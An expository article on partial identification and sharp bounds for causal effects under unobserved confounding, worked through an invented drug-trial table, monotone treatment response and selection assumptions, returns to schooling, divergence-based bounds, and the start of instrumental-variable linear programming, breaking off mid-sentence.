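# Sharp Bounds on Causal Effects under Unobserved Confounding

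## Causal models, hidden confounding and what a sharp bound is

Sharp bounds on a causal effect are the smallest and largest values the effect could have, given the data and a stated set of assumptions. Statisticians, epidemiologists, economists and computer scientists compute them when the data alone do not determine the effect, usually because of unobserved confounding. This occurs when an unmeasured factor influences both who receives a treatment and how they fare afterwards. Comparing treated with untreated people then mixes the effect of the treatment with differences that already existed between the groups. Most methods of causal inference either assume there are no such factors or rely on a study design that neutralises them, and then give a single number, whereas bounding gives a range. The wider field is called partial identification.

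James Robins (1989) and Charles Manski (1990) derived bounds on treatment effects without assuming any particular shape for the relation between treatment and outcome. In *Counterfactual Probabilities* (1994; online 2013), Balke and Pearl recast the problem as an optimisation over every causal mechanism consistent with the observed probabilities. They noted that the earlier bounds were wider than necessary for trials in which some patients ignore their assigned treatment.

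### Models, interventions and effects

A *structural causal model* is a set of functions that determine each observed variable from its direct causes and from unobserved factors, together with a probability distribution over those factors. For example, a patient takes a drug (X=1) if their general health U is good, and recovers (Y=1) if they took the drug or U is good. In *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds*, Bellot (2026) writes the function for a variable V as V ← f_V(PA_V, U_V), where PA_V stands for the observed direct causes and U_V for the unobserved ones. The unobserved factors are the only source of randomness in the model, so their values for a patient determine all of that patient's observed variables.

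A *causal diagram* is the same model without the formulas. It has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and a two-headed arrow between variables that share an unobserved cause. The drug example has the diagram X → Y together with X ↔ Y. Most of a diagram's content is in its missing arrows, because a missing arrow rules out a direct effect, while an arrow that is present allows for an effect that may be zero.

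An *intervention*, written do(X=x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, including the hidden factors. Under do(X=1), every patient takes the drug, whatever they would have chosen. P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is therefore the recovery rate if everyone took the drug. It can differ from P(Y=1 | X=1), the recovery rate among patients who actually took it, because those patients may not be representative.

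The *potential outcome* Y_x is the value Y would take for a given unit if an intervention set X to x. A patient with Y_1=1 and Y_0=0 would recover with the drug but not without it. Every patient has both potential outcomes, but the data show only the one for the treatment the patient received, so Y equals Y_1 for the treated and Y_0 for the untreated. Like most of the literature, Qi and Xiong (2026) call this link consistency in *The Missing Corner*. Across a population, P(Y_x=1) and P(Y=1 | do(X=x)) are two notations for the same probability.

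The *average treatment effect*, or ATE, is the mean outcome if everyone received the treatment minus the mean outcome if no one did. For a yes-or-no outcome such as recovery, it is P(Y_1=1) − P(Y_0=1). An ATE of 0.10 then means that 100 more patients per 1,000 would recover if all of them took the drug than if none did.

An *unobserved confounder* is an unmeasured factor that influences both the treatment and the outcome. For example, general health is an unobserved confounder if it is not measured and being healthier makes patients more likely both to seek out the drug and to recover without it.

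### One table, two explanations

Take an invented record of 1,000 patients, 400 of whom chose to take a drug. The entries are proportions of the whole group.

| | Recovered (Y=1) | Did not recover (Y=0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug (X=1) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Did not take it (X=0) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The recovery rate was 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 among those who took the drug and 0.20/0.60 = 0.33 among those who did not. The difference is 0.42, but it may not equal the drug's causal effect if there is hidden confounding.

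Stopping there would be right under the following model. Each patient takes the drug with probability 0.40, for reasons unrelated to recovery, such as a lottery. A separate hidden factor, uniform between 0 and 1, determines recovery. A treated patient recovers if it is below 0.75, and an untreated patient recovers if it is below 1/3. The four cell probabilities are 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30, 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10, 0.60 × 1/3 = 0.20 and 0.60 × 2/3 = 0.40, which match the table exactly. There is no confounding, and the ATE is 0.42.

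Now suppose instead that half the patients are in good general health and half are not, and that nobody recorded which. All the healthy patients recover and none of the unhealthy ones do, with or without the drug. Healthy patients choose the drug with probability 0.60, and unhealthy patients choose it with probability 0.20. The cells are 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 for treated and recovered, 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10 for treated and not recovered, 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20 for untreated and recovered, and 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40 for untreated and not recovered. This is exactly the same table as before, although in this model the drug has no effect on anyone.

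| | No confounding | Healthier people choose the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the observed table | exact | exact |
| P(Y=1 \| do(X=1)) | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| P(Y=1 \| do(X=0)) | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| ATE | 0.42 | 0 |

If a health service gave the drug to all 1,000 patients, 750 would recover under one model and 500 under the other. No statistical test on the table can distinguish the models, because both imply the same probabilities for everything in it.

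The table is also consistent with ATEs other than 0 and 0.42. Suppose a hidden coin flip assigns each patient to the first model with probability λ and to the second otherwise. Both groups reproduce the table, so the mixture does too, and its ATE is λ × 0.42. Every number between 0 and 0.42 is therefore the ATE of some model that fits the table perfectly, and so are many numbers outside that range.

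Balke and Pearl illustrate a related ambiguity with a party. Bob comes 90% of the time when Ann does, and stays away 90% of the time when she does not. Tonight both are absent, and we want to know the probability that Bob would have come if Ann had. If he misses parties only because he is sometimes ill or has a paper to finish, the probability is 90%. If he misses them only because he is sometimes angry with Ann and does the opposite of whatever she does, it is 100%, because he would have come tonight if he were angry. Nothing confounds Ann's attendance with Bob's in this story, so if we made Ann go to parties, Bob would come to 90% of them under either mechanism. Only the answer about tonight depends on the mechanism. With a hidden common cause, as in the drug example, even the population average becomes ambiguous.

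### The definition

A bound depends on three inputs: the query Q, the distribution P of the observed variables, and a set of assumptions A. The query is the causal quantity of interest, such as the ATE or P(Y=1 | do(X=1)). For now, we treat P as known exactly. The assumptions include the causal diagram and anything else the analyst is prepared to defend, such as that the drug never does harm.

A model M is *compatible* if it satisfies A and generates exactly the distribution P. The *identified set* collects the values of the query over all such models:

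Θ(P, A) = { Q(M) : M satisfies A and P_M = P }

The *sharp bounds* are the two ends of that set:

lower bound = inf Θ(P, A), upper bound = sup Θ(P, A)

The infimum is the largest number that no member of the set falls below, and the supremum is the smallest number that no member exceeds. Bellot gives the same definition but with "min" and "max", which makes a small difference discussed below.

The search covers an enormous family of causal models because the definition doesn't limit what the unobserved factors may be. They could be a single number, a genome or a life history, so trying the models one at a time would be hopeless. With discrete variables, the search becomes manageable because only finitely many patterns of response can matter, but the definition doesn't depend on any method of computing the bound.

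If the identified set has a single member, the query is *point identified*, and the lower and upper bounds are equal. For the 1,000 patients, adding the assumption of no unobserved confounding makes both bounds 0.42. If the identified set is empty, no model satisfies the assumptions and fits the data, so at least one assumption is wrong. *An Automated Approach to Causal Inference in Discrete Settings* (Duarte, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2023) presents a program that computes sharp bounds and alerts the user when the assumptions conflict with the data.

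### Valid bounds and sharp bounds

An interval is *valid* if it contains the whole identified set. The ATE on a yes-or-no outcome always lies between −1 and 1, so [−1, 1] is valid for every possible table and therefore uninformative. Sharp bounds are the endpoints of the narrowest valid interval. With no assumptions beyond the diagram X → Y, X ↔ Y, they are −0.30 and 0.70 for the 1,000 patients. The lower bound is minus the sum of two cells of the table, treated without recovery (0.10) and recovered without treatment (0.20). Jonzon, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) credit this formula to Robins in *Adding covariates to bounds*.

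An interval can also be too narrow. Every value in the range [0, 0.42] from the hidden-coin argument is attainable, but the range is not a valid bound because other compatible models give effects below 0 or above 0.42. Duarte and colleagues warn that ordinary optimisation software can produce such intervals. It starts from a compatible model, moves to more extreme ones, gets stuck, and returns an interval that leaves out part of the identified set. This error is more dangerous than a loose interval because it may rule out the true effect, whereas a loose interval is only less informative than the data allow.

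Jonzon and colleagues state the two properties for a formula L that turns an observed distribution into a lower bound. L is valid if, for every model M that satisfies the assumptions,

L(P_M) ≤ Q(M)

and a valid L is sharp if, for every distribution P that the assumptions allow and every ε > 0, some compatible model has

Q(M) < L(P) + ε

Upper bounds are defined the same way, with the inequalities reversed. In both cases, a sharp formula must give the exact endpoint for every distribution. A formula that gives the exact endpoint on one table but a loose bound on another is valid but not sharp.

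The ε is needed because compatible models may approach an endpoint without reaching it. Suppose the analyst of the 1,000 patients also assumes that the drug has some benefit on average, however small, so that ATE > 0. The identified set becomes every number above 0 up to and including 0.70. The sharp lower bound is its infimum, 0, but no compatible model has an ATE of exactly 0, though some come arbitrarily close. A compatible model does attain the upper bound of 0.70. Qi and Xiong reserve "sharp" for a bound that some admissible model attains, while Duarte and colleagues say they ignore the distinction, as people in numerical optimisation usually do. The distinction has little practical importance, but a proof of sharpness that works by exhibiting an extreme model will fail when no such model exists.

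Sharp bounds are the endpoints of the identified set, but the values between them are not guaranteed to be possible. For the 1,000 patients with no added assumptions, every value between the bounds is possible, because the hidden coin can mix the model with the smallest ATE and the model with the largest in any proportion, which varies the ATE continuously from −0.30 to 0.70. This argument works only if the assumptions permit the coin. A diagram may assert, for example, that two hidden causes are independent of each other, and a coin that influenced both would make them dependent.

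As an artificial example, suppose people agree that the drug changes the recovery rate by at least ten percentage points but disagree about the direction. The identified set is then [−0.30, −0.10] together with [0.10, 0.70]. The sharp bounds are still −0.30 and 0.70, so they don't show that an effect of zero has been ruled out. Duarte and colleagues give a purely numerical example in which the constraint x³ − x² + 0.1 ≤ 0 requires x to be either at most −0.280 or between 0.413 and 0.867. Constraints with products of unknowns arise easily when a diagram contains several independent hidden causes, so the possibility of such a gap is not far-fetched.

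### Why more patients do not help

A study with a finite sample and a hidden confounder has two kinds of uncertainty. *Sampling error* arises because 1,000 patients are not the whole population, and another 1,000 would give slightly different proportions. It shrinks as the sample grows. *Identification uncertainty* remains even when the proportions are known exactly, because different models compatible with those proportions give different values for the query. Qi and Xiong write that the range can contain several values "even with unlimited data", because the unobserved potential outcomes remain unspecified.

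In the drug table, a standard 95% confidence interval for the difference in recovery rates runs from about 0.36 to 0.47 with 1,000 patients, and from about 0.415 to 0.418 with a million patients and the same proportions. Both intervals exclude zero, although the model in which the drug does nothing fits both samples perfectly. A confidence interval measures how precisely the study has estimated the difference between the two groups, not whether that difference is the effect of the drug. In *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals*, a thesis that compares bounding methods, Maringgele (2025) includes confidence intervals from ordinary regression as a benchmark and says that reading them as bounds has no causal justification under unobserved confounding.

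Estimates of the sharp bounds have sampling error. The margin of error for each endpoint, −0.30 and 0.70, is about 0.03 with 1,000 patients and below 0.001 with a million. The distance between the endpoints stays at 1.00 because more patients of the same kind only make the estimate of P more precise, and even knowing P exactly would not determine the causal effect.

Cooper, Duarte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning From Imperfect Research Designs* that with a binary treatment, a binary outcome and unobserved confounding, the bounds on the ATE always have width one unless the analyst adds assumptions, even after adjustment for observed confounders. So although recording more about each patient often reduces bias, it cannot by itself narrow the interval. An interval of width one between −1 and 1 always contains zero, so without further assumptions such data cannot establish even whether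 the treatment helps or harms.

Experimental data can narrow the interval. Suppose researchers draw a random sample from the same population and give everyone in it the drug. This determines P(Y=1 | do(X=1)), leaving unknown only what would have happened to the original 400 treated patients without the drug. The width of the ATE interval falls from 1 to 0.40. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) formulates this as an optimisation problem in which each experimental result adds an equation that every compatible model must satisfy.

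### What assumptions buy, and what sharpness is relative to

Assumptions, like experiments, can narrow the interval by ruling out models. Every model that satisfies a longer list of assumptions also satisfies any shorter list contained in it, so adding assumptions cannot add values to the identified set. The lower bound therefore cannot fall, and the upper bound cannot rise.

Cooper and colleagues work through a simulated example in which the true ATE of a college education on whether a person votes is 0.13. Parents' social and economic status, high or low, is an observed confounder, and there are also unobserved ones. Adjusting for parental status alone gives an estimate of 0.72, more than five times the true value. The sharp bounds are [−0.16, 0.84], which contain the true value but do not determine its sign. They then assume that, at any given level of education, people from high-status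 families would on average vote at least as often as people from low-status families, which narrows the bounds to [0.10, 0.84]. If this assumption holds, the effect must be positive, and its true value is near the bottom of the range. Sampling error widened the original bounds, which span one unit, by only 0.02 at each end, giving a 95% confidence interval of [−0.18, 0.86].

A false assumption rules out models just as effectively as a true one, and it may rule out the true model. In the drug example, suppose that healthier people choose treatment and the drug does nothing. An analyst who assumes no confounding gets an interval containing a single point, 0.42. This interval is valid and sharp under that assumption, but it is wrong because the assumption is false. Cooper and colleagues therefore ask that such restrictions rest on subject knowledge or earlier evidence, and suggest writing them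 down once the query is settled, perhaps in a preregistration.

An interval is sharp only relative to particular data and assumptions. Jonzon and colleagues use a table that can be read as describing two clinics of equal size. One treats everybody, the other treats nobody, and every patient at both recovers. Suppose the clinics draw different sorts of patients. Then the patients at the first clinic might all have failed to recover without treatment, or those at the second might all have failed to recover with it, and the sharp bounds on the ATE are −0.50 and 0.50. If instead a coin flip sent each patient to one of the clinics, and the clinics differ only in treatment, then everyone would recover with or without treatment and the ATE is exactly 0. The data are the same in both cases, and the interval [−0.50, 0.50] is valid in both, but in the second it is wider than necessary. Similarly, the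 early bounds of Robins and Manski are sharp for a table of treatment and outcome alone, but not when treatment was assigned at random and some patients did not comply. *Lee Bounds for Random Objects* (2026) calls any set that contains the sharp identified set a valid identified set, so a set can remain valid when new information means it is no longer the smallest.

Sharp bounds depend on the query as well as on the data and the assumptions. Subtracting the sharp bounds for P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) from those for P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) gives sharp bounds on the ATE for the 1,000 patients, but not in general, because a model that maximizes P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) may not minimize P(Y=1 | do(X=0)). Qi and Xiong give a geometric example in which the compatible pairs of means, untreated first and treated second, lie on the line segment from (0.3, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.7). The untreated mean ranges over [0.3, 0.5] and the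 treated mean over [0.5, 0.7], and both ranges are sharp. Subtracting them gives an ATE anywhere from 0 to 0.4, even though the ATE is exactly 0.2 at every point on the segment.

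## Bounds from the observed data and simple assumptions about direction

The simplest bounds on a causal effect use only the observed probabilities and the fact that a share of patients cannot be negative or exceed the size of the group it comes from. To find the recovery rate if all 1,000 patients took the drug, split them by what they actually did:

P(Y_1=1) = P(Y_1=1, X=1) + P(Y_1=1, X=0)

We observe Y_1 for patients who took the drug, so the first term is P(X=1, Y=1) = 0.30, from the table. The second term is the share of patients who went without the drug but would have recovered with it. We can't observe this share, which *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019), a post on an econometrics blog, describes as the problem of the missing counterfactual. The second term is at least 0 and at most 0.60, the share of patients who went without the drug, so P(Y_1=1) lies between 0.30 and 0.90.

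The same split works for any treatment value x and outcome y. With P(x,y) short for P(X=x, Y=y), it gives

P(x,y) ≤ P(Y_x=y) ≤ P(x,y) + 1 − P(x)

The interval for the untreated recovery rate P(Y_0=1) is [0.20, 0.60]. Manski circulated *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* as a working paper in 1989 and published it in 1990. *Towards Bounding Causal Effects under Markov Equivalence* (Bellot, 2023) credits Manski and Robins with the formula and calls its two ends the "natural bounds".

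The width of the interval is 1 − P(x), the share of people who did not receive x, so the bounds are wide for rare treatments. In one of the software examples in Bellot's 2026 paper, about 43% of people received one level of a three-level treatment, and the probability of a good outcome at that level lies in [0.158, 0.730]. In another, with four levels, only 14% received the level in question, and the interval is [0.023, 0.882].

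The ATE is at least the lowest treated rate minus the highest untreated rate, 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30, and at most the highest treated rate minus the lowest untreated rate, 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70.

### Two models that reach the endpoints

The derivation shows that these intervals are valid. Building a compatible model for each endpoint is enough to show that they are also sharp.

Give each patient a hidden factor U with two parts, u_X and u_Y. The first is the treatment the patient chooses, and the second is the outcome that follows that choice. Draw the pair with the probabilities in the table, so that (1,1) has probability 0.30, and so on. Let X take the value u_X, and let Y take the value u_Y whenever X = u_X. The model then reproduces the table exactly, whatever it implies about patients who receive the treatment they did not choose. That part is free, and there are two extreme ways to fill it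 in:

- Pessimistic model: if X ≠ u_X, then Y = 1 − X.
- Optimistic model: if X ≠ u_X, then Y = X.

In the pessimistic model, nobody who did not take the drug would have recovered with it, and everybody who took it would have recovered without it. So P(Y_1=1) = 0.30, P(Y_0=1) = 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60, and the ATE is −0.30. In the optimistic model, P(Y_1=1) = 0.90, P(Y_0=1) = 0.20, and the ATE is 0.70. Both models have the diagram X → Y, X ↔ Y, so both are compatible and the bounds are sharp.

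The construction also justifies subtracting the bounds on the two rates, because one model has both the lowest treated rate and the highest untreated rate, and another has both the highest treated rate and the lowest untreated rate.

The pessimistic model is medically implausible. A doctor would probably dismiss it, but doing so requires knowledge that is in neither the table nor the diagram.

### Why the interval always contains zero

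Writing out the endpoints for a general table gives

lower bound = −[P(X=1, Y=0) + P(X=0, Y=1)]

upper bound = P(X=1, Y=1) + P(X=0, Y=0)

The upper bound is the share of patients who either took the drug and recovered or did neither. The lower bound is the negative of the share of all other patients. Neither share can be negative and the two add up to 1, so the interval always contains zero and has width 1.

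The interval includes 0 even when the data are as favourable to the drug as possible. Suppose every treated patient recovers and no untreated patient does. The interval for the ATE is then [0, 1]. An ATE of 0 is still possible because the patients who chose the drug may be exactly those who would have recovered without it.

### Assuming that the treatment never harms

*Monotone treatment response* (MTR) is the assumption that more treatment never makes anyone's outcome worse. For the drug, it means Y_1 ≥ Y_0 for every patient. *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables* (Manski and Pepper, 2008) states it for any ordered treatment, such as years of schooling.

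Under MTR, the 20% of patients who recovered without the drug would also have recovered with it, so P(Y_1=1) is at least 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. The 10% who took the drug and did not recover would not have recovered without it either. Among patients who took the drug, only the 30% who recovered could also have recovered without it, so P(Y_0=1) is at most 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50. The ATE interval becomes [0, 0.70]. The upper bound stays at 0.70 because the drug harms nobody in the optimistic model, which therefore already satisfies MTR.

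The new lower bound of zero restates the assumption, so we cannot use MTR to show that the drug works. MTR is more useful for bounding the separate recovery rates. Under MTR, at least half of the patients would recover if everyone took the drug, whereas the data alone imply only that at least 30% would.

MTR must hold for every patient, so a single fatal allergic reaction makes it false. But rare violations change the ATE bounds only slightly. The ATE is the share of patients the drug helps minus the share it harms, so if the drug harms at most 2% of patients, the lower bound falls only from 0 to −0.02. MTR is much less plausible when harm could be common. For instance, a job-training course may keep some participants from getting jobs they would have found during the weeks they spent in class.

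### Assuming who chooses the treatment

*Monotone treatment selection*, or MTS, compares different people under the same treatment, whereas MTR compares the same person under different treatments. It says that the patients who took the drug would do at least as well on average as the others if both groups took it, and also if neither did:

E[Y_t | X=1] ≥ E[Y_t | X=0] for t = 0 and t = 1

Replacing the inequality with an equality gives the usual assumption of no confounding, at least for averages. MTS allows confounding but fixes its direction.

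Among the treated, 75% recovered. Under MTS, at most 75% of the untreated would have recovered with the drug, so P(Y_1=1) is at most 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.75. One third of the untreated recovered, so at least one third of the treated would have recovered without the drug, and P(Y_0=1) is at least 0.20 + 0.40 × 1/3 = 0.33. The upper bound on the ATE drops from 0.70 to 0.42.

| Assumptions | P(Y_1=1) | P(Y_0=1) | ATE |
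|---|---|---|---|
| None | [0.30, 0.90] | [0.20, 0.60] | [−0.30, 0.70] |
| MTR | [0.50, 0.90] | [0.20, 0.50] | [0, 0.70] |
| MTS | [0.30, 0.75] | [0.33, 0.60] | [−0.30, 0.42] |
| MTR and MTS | [0.50, 0.75] | [0.33, 0.50] | [0, 0.42] |
| MTS in the opposite direction | [0.75, 0.90] | [0.20, 0.33] | [0.42, 0.70] |

The two explanations of the table in the first section give the smallest and largest effects that MTR and MTS together allow. The effect is 0 if healthier people choose a useless drug, and 0.42 if there is no confounding. Under MTS, confounding can only exaggerate the drug's benefit, so the simple difference in recovery rates is an upper bound on the effect.

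Bellot makes the same comparison with invented job-training data. Without assumptions, the employment rate if everyone took the course lies in [0.350, 0.850]. MTR raises the lower bound to 0.550, MTS lowers the upper bound to 0.700, and the two together give [0.550, 0.700].

The last row of the drug table is for selection in the opposite direction. If doctors steer the drug towards the sickest patients, so that the treated would do no better than the untreated whether both groups took the drug or neither did, the ATE is at least 0.42. The intervals for the two directions share only one point, so an analyst who assumes the wrong direction will probably report an interval that excludes the true ATE.

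It is easy to choose the wrong direction, because many treatments go to people who are already badly off. Children who receive school lunches may be in poorer health than those who don't, and the common explanation is that the families who sign up differ from those who do not. *The impact of the National School Lunch Program on child health* uses monotone selection to express this explanation. The assumption there must be that recipients would be in worse health than non-recipients with or without the lunches.

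The data can sometimes refute MTR and MTS together. As the teaching notes *Manski Bounds* point out, the pair implies that the average observed outcome never falls as the treatment rises. The reason is a short chain of inequalities:

E[Y | X=1] = E[Y_1 | X=1] ≥ E[Y_1 | X=0] ≥ E[Y_0 | X=0] = E[Y | X=0]

The first inequality is MTS and the second is MTR. If the treated had recovered less often than the untreated, at least one of the two would have to be false. In the drug table the treated recovered more often, at 0.75 against 0.33, but this is only weak support for the assumptions, because the pessimistic model produces the same table even though the drug harms 30% of the patients in that model.

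### The returns to schooling

These assumptions are best known for their application to the effect of schooling on wages. Economists usually estimate this effect with an instrument, a variable that shifts schooling but is otherwise unrelated to pay, and they often disagree about whether an instrument qualifies. Manski and Pepper proposed weaker assumptions that more people might accept. Under MTR, an extra year of school never lowers a person's wage. Under MTS, people who chose more schooling would earn at least as much on average as those who chose less if both groups had the same amount, perhaps because they are more able.

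Both assumptions are plausible, but either could fail. MTR fails if someone who would have prospered by joining the family business at 16 earns less after four years of college. MTS fails if people with poor job prospects stay in school longer because they can't find work.

Manski and Pepper (1998), in *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling*, analysed wages reported by white men in the US National Longitudinal Survey of Youth. They added the men's scores on the AFQT, the US military's aptitude test, as a *monotone instrument*. This assumes that if the men all had the same schooling, those with higher scores would on average earn at least as much as those with lower scores. The first section's restriction on voting and parental status is the same kind of assumption.

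With a monotone instrument, the bounds for one group can tighten the bounds for another. Suppose the no-assumption interval for P(Y_1=1) is [0.30, 0.90] in a low-scoring group and [0.20, 0.70] in a high-scoring one. If we assume that the high scorers do at least as well as the low scorers, the high scorers' lower bound rises to 0.30 and the low scorers' upper bound falls to 0.70. If both ends of the intervals already rose with the score, the assumption would change nothing. In the wage data, Manski and Pepper found that the test score had "little identifying power" by itself, but combining it with MTR and MTS gave "fairly tight bounds" on the returns to schooling.

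Okumura and Usui (2014), in *Concave-monotone treatment response and monotone treatment selection*, narrowed the range further by assuming diminishing returns, so that each extra year of schooling adds no more than the year before. If pay with no schooling cannot be negative, this limits how much more schooling can raise anyone's wage. A person who earns $18 an hour after 12 years of school could earn at most 18 × 16/12 = $24 after 16. With data from the same survey, their upper bounds were substantially smaller than those from MTR and MTS alone, and fell within the range of earlier point estimates that assume every year of schooling adds the same amount. Diminishing returns is a strong assumption, since the last year of a degree may add more to wages than the year before it if employers reward the diploma.

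### When the outcome has no upper limit

Wages raise a difficulty that recovery did not. Suppose 40% of workers have a degree and earn $30 an hour on average, while the other 60% earn $20. The average wage if everyone had a degree is

E[Y_1] = 0.40 × 30 + 0.60 × E[Y_1 | X=0]

With a yes-or-no outcome, the missing average lies between 0 and 1. A wage has a minimum of zero but no obvious maximum. If one non-graduate in 1,000 would earn $1 million an hour with a degree, that would add $600 to E[Y_1], and the observed wages can't rule this out. A higher wage would add more, so E[Y_1] has no upper bound. More data on graduates would not help, because the missing wages are those that non-graduates would earn with a degree.

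If the outcome must lie between known limits K_0 and K_1, the earlier argument still applies and the ATE interval has width K_1 − K_0. With a lower limit of zero, a cap of $200 an hour would give an interval $200 wide. The interval depends heavily on the cap, which the analyst has to justify.

Assumptions about direction can replace the cap:

| Assumptions | Average wage if all had a degree | Average wage if none did | Average effect |
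|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12 or more | $12 or more | anything |
| MTR | $24 or more | $12 to $24 | $0 or more |
| MTS | $12 to $30 | $20 or more | $10 or less |
| MTR and MTS | $24 to $30 | $20 to $24 | $0 to $10 |

Each assumption alone bounds the effect on one side. Together they imply that non-graduates, had they graduated, would earn on average between the $20 they earn now and the $30 that graduates earn. Manski and Pepper single out this combination because it gives informative bounds even when the outcome is unbounded.

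Another option is to bound something other than the average. The no-assumption formula applies to any event, including the event that a wage is below $25, so it bounds the whole distribution of Y_x even when the mean can't be bounded. It also bounds the median if more than half of the people received x. In the example, 60% of workers have no degree. If nobody had a degree, the median wage must lie between the 17th and 83rd percentiles of what workers without a degree earn now, whatever the missing wages are.

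### Bounding the distance between two distributions

Jung and Kang (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding*, limit how far the interventional distribution can be from the observed one, then use that limit to derive an interval for the effect. They say the result needs no instrument, no chosen limit on the strength of confounding and no bound on the outcome. The limit on the distance holds in general, but the claim that the outcome can be unbounded does not.

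Let P_x be the distribution of Y among people who received x, and Q_x its distribution if everyone received x. Let e be the propensity, the probability of receiving x. Jung and Kang measure distance with an *f-divergence*:

D_f(P_x ‖ Q_x) = the average under Q_x of f(dP_x/dQ_x)

Here dP_x/dQ_x is how many times as likely an outcome is under P_x as under Q_x, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so the divergence between identical distributions is zero. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Choosing f(t) = ½|t − 1| gives the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two distributions.

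Their proof has three steps.

1. Take the hidden factors and treatment choices of the whole population, and keep only the people who chose x. This removes a share 1 − e and scales up the rest by 1/e. The ratio of the new distribution to the old one is therefore 1/e for the people who remain and 0 for those removed, and the divergence between the two is exactly e·f(1/e) + (1 − e)·f(0).
2. Give treatment x to everyone in both populations and work out their outcomes. The whole population produces Q_x. The people who chose x produce P_x, since they were going to receive x anyway.
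3. Apply the data-processing inequality, which says that passing two distributions through the same mechanism cannot increase an f-divergence between them.

The result is

D_f(P_x ‖ Q_x) ≤ e·f(1/e) + (1 − e)·f(0)

The right-hand side depends only on the propensity e, which we can estimate from the data. It shrinks to zero as e approaches 1, because almost no one's outcome under x is then missing. If covariates are measured, the same inequality holds at each covariate value, using the propensity for that value.

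To get an interval for the mean, Jung and Kang search over every distribution within this distance of P_x. They rewrite the upper end as a minimisation over two numbers, λ > 0 and u:

upper end = min over λ and u of { λη + u + λ·E[ g*((Y − u)/λ) | X=x ] }

Here η is the limit on the divergence, and g* is a function derived from f. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, g*(t) is −1 − log(−t) when t is negative and infinite otherwise. The formula is therefore finite only if u is larger than essentially every possible outcome among people who received x. If their outcomes have no upper limit, no such u exists and the upper end is infinite. The other four divergences in the paper have similar cut-offs.

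So a finite interval requires two more conditions. The people who did not receive x would, under x, have outcomes within the range that occurs among those who did, and that range must be finite. The paper assumes the first condition through mutual absolute continuity, which means that P_x and Q_x give zero probability to the same sets of outcomes. Data on graduates cannot establish this condition, because it concerns the outcomes that people without a degree would have if they had one. The second condition is a bound on the outcome, which the method was supposed to avoid.

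With that condition, the simple split already gives a finite interval. If graduates' wages range from $12 to $80, the average wage if everyone had a degree lies between 0.40 × 30 + 0.60 × 12 = $19.20 and 0.40 × 30 + 0.60 × 80 = $60.

The split is also tighter. It says that Q_x is a mixture of P_x, with weight e, and an unknown distribution for everyone else, with weight 1 − e. Every such mixture satisfies the divergence limit, but many distributions that satisfy the limit are not mixtures of this form. For the drug, where e = 0.40 and P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.75, the intervals for P(Y_1=1) are:

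| Method | Limit on the divergence | Interval for P(Y_1=1) |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the population | none needed | [0.30, 0.90] |
| Chi-square | (1 − e)/(2e) = 0.75 | [0.23, 0.97] |
| Kullback–Leibler | −log e = 0.92 | [0.15, 1.00] |
| Total variation | 1 − e = 0.60 | [0.15, 1.00] |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.27 | [0.07, 1.00] |
| Hellinger | 1 − √e = 0.37 | [0.03, 1.00] |

The intervals that Jung and Kang call sharp are the exact extremes over all distributions within the permitted distance, but some of those distributions can't be produced by any compatible causal model. For this table, even combining all five divergences only narrows the interval to [0.23, 0.97].

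Jung and Kang tested the method on simulated data with heavy-tailed outcomes, and on data from a trial of home visits to infants, where they hid 20 of the 25 background variables. The estimated intervals contained the true values across the range of propensities. This is evidence that the intervals are valid in those settings, but intervals that were wider than necessary would also contain the true values. The simulated outcomes have no maximum, so the population intervals should be infinite. The estimates can still be finite because any sample has a largest observation.

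## Using an instrument: bounds by linear programming

In a randomised trial, a lottery assigns patients to the drug group or the control group, but some in the drug group skip the drug, and some in the control group may get it elsewhere. Let Z be the assignment, with Z=1 for the drug group, and let X be what the patient actually takes. Patients who ignore their assignment may be sicker or healthier than the rest, so X and the outcome Y can still share a hidden cause. Z shares no cause with Y, because the lottery sets Z.

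The assignment Z is an *instrument* if it also affects X and affects Y only through X. The diagram is then Z → X → Y together with X ↔ Y. The requirement that Z affects Y only through X is the *exclusion restriction*. A placebo makes it more plausible, because patients can't react to their assignment if they don't know it.

Comparing the groups as assigned gives the *intention-to-treat effect*, which is the effect of telling people to take the drug, whereas the ATE is the effect of taking it. An instrument doesn't usually determine the ATE, but it can narrow the interval a lot.

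### Sixteen types of patient

The hidden factors may be anything, but they matter only through how a patient responds. Treatment can depend on assignment in four ways. *Never-takers* go without the drug in either group, and *always-takers* take it in either group. *Compliers* follow their assignment, and *defiers* do the opposite. The outcome can also depend on treatment in four ways. Some patients never recover and some always do, while the drug helps others (Y_0=0, Y_1=1) and hurts the rest (Y_0=1, Y_1=0). These classes are called *response types*, and combining the two sets of four gives 16 types of patient.

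The table shows what the trial would record for each type. Each pair of digits gives X and then Y, and the control group's pair comes before the drug group's. For example, a complier whom the drug helps would be recorded as 00 in the control group and 11 in the drug group.

| | Never recovers | Helped | Hurt | Always recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-taker | 00, 00 | 00, 00 | 01, 01 | 01, 01 |
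| Complier | 00, 10 | 00, 11 | 01, 10 | 01, 11 |
| Defier | 10, 00 | 11, 00 | 10, 01 | 11, 01 |
| Always-taker | 10, 10 | 11, 11 | 10, 10 | 11, 11 |

The unknowns are the population shares of the 16 types, written q(type). The ATE is the total share in the "Helped" column minus the total share in the "Hurt" column.

Now write c_xy for the share of the control group with X=x and Y=y, and t_xy for the same share of the drug group. Each of these eight observed numbers is the sum of four unknown shares. For example, the types that show 11 in the drug group give

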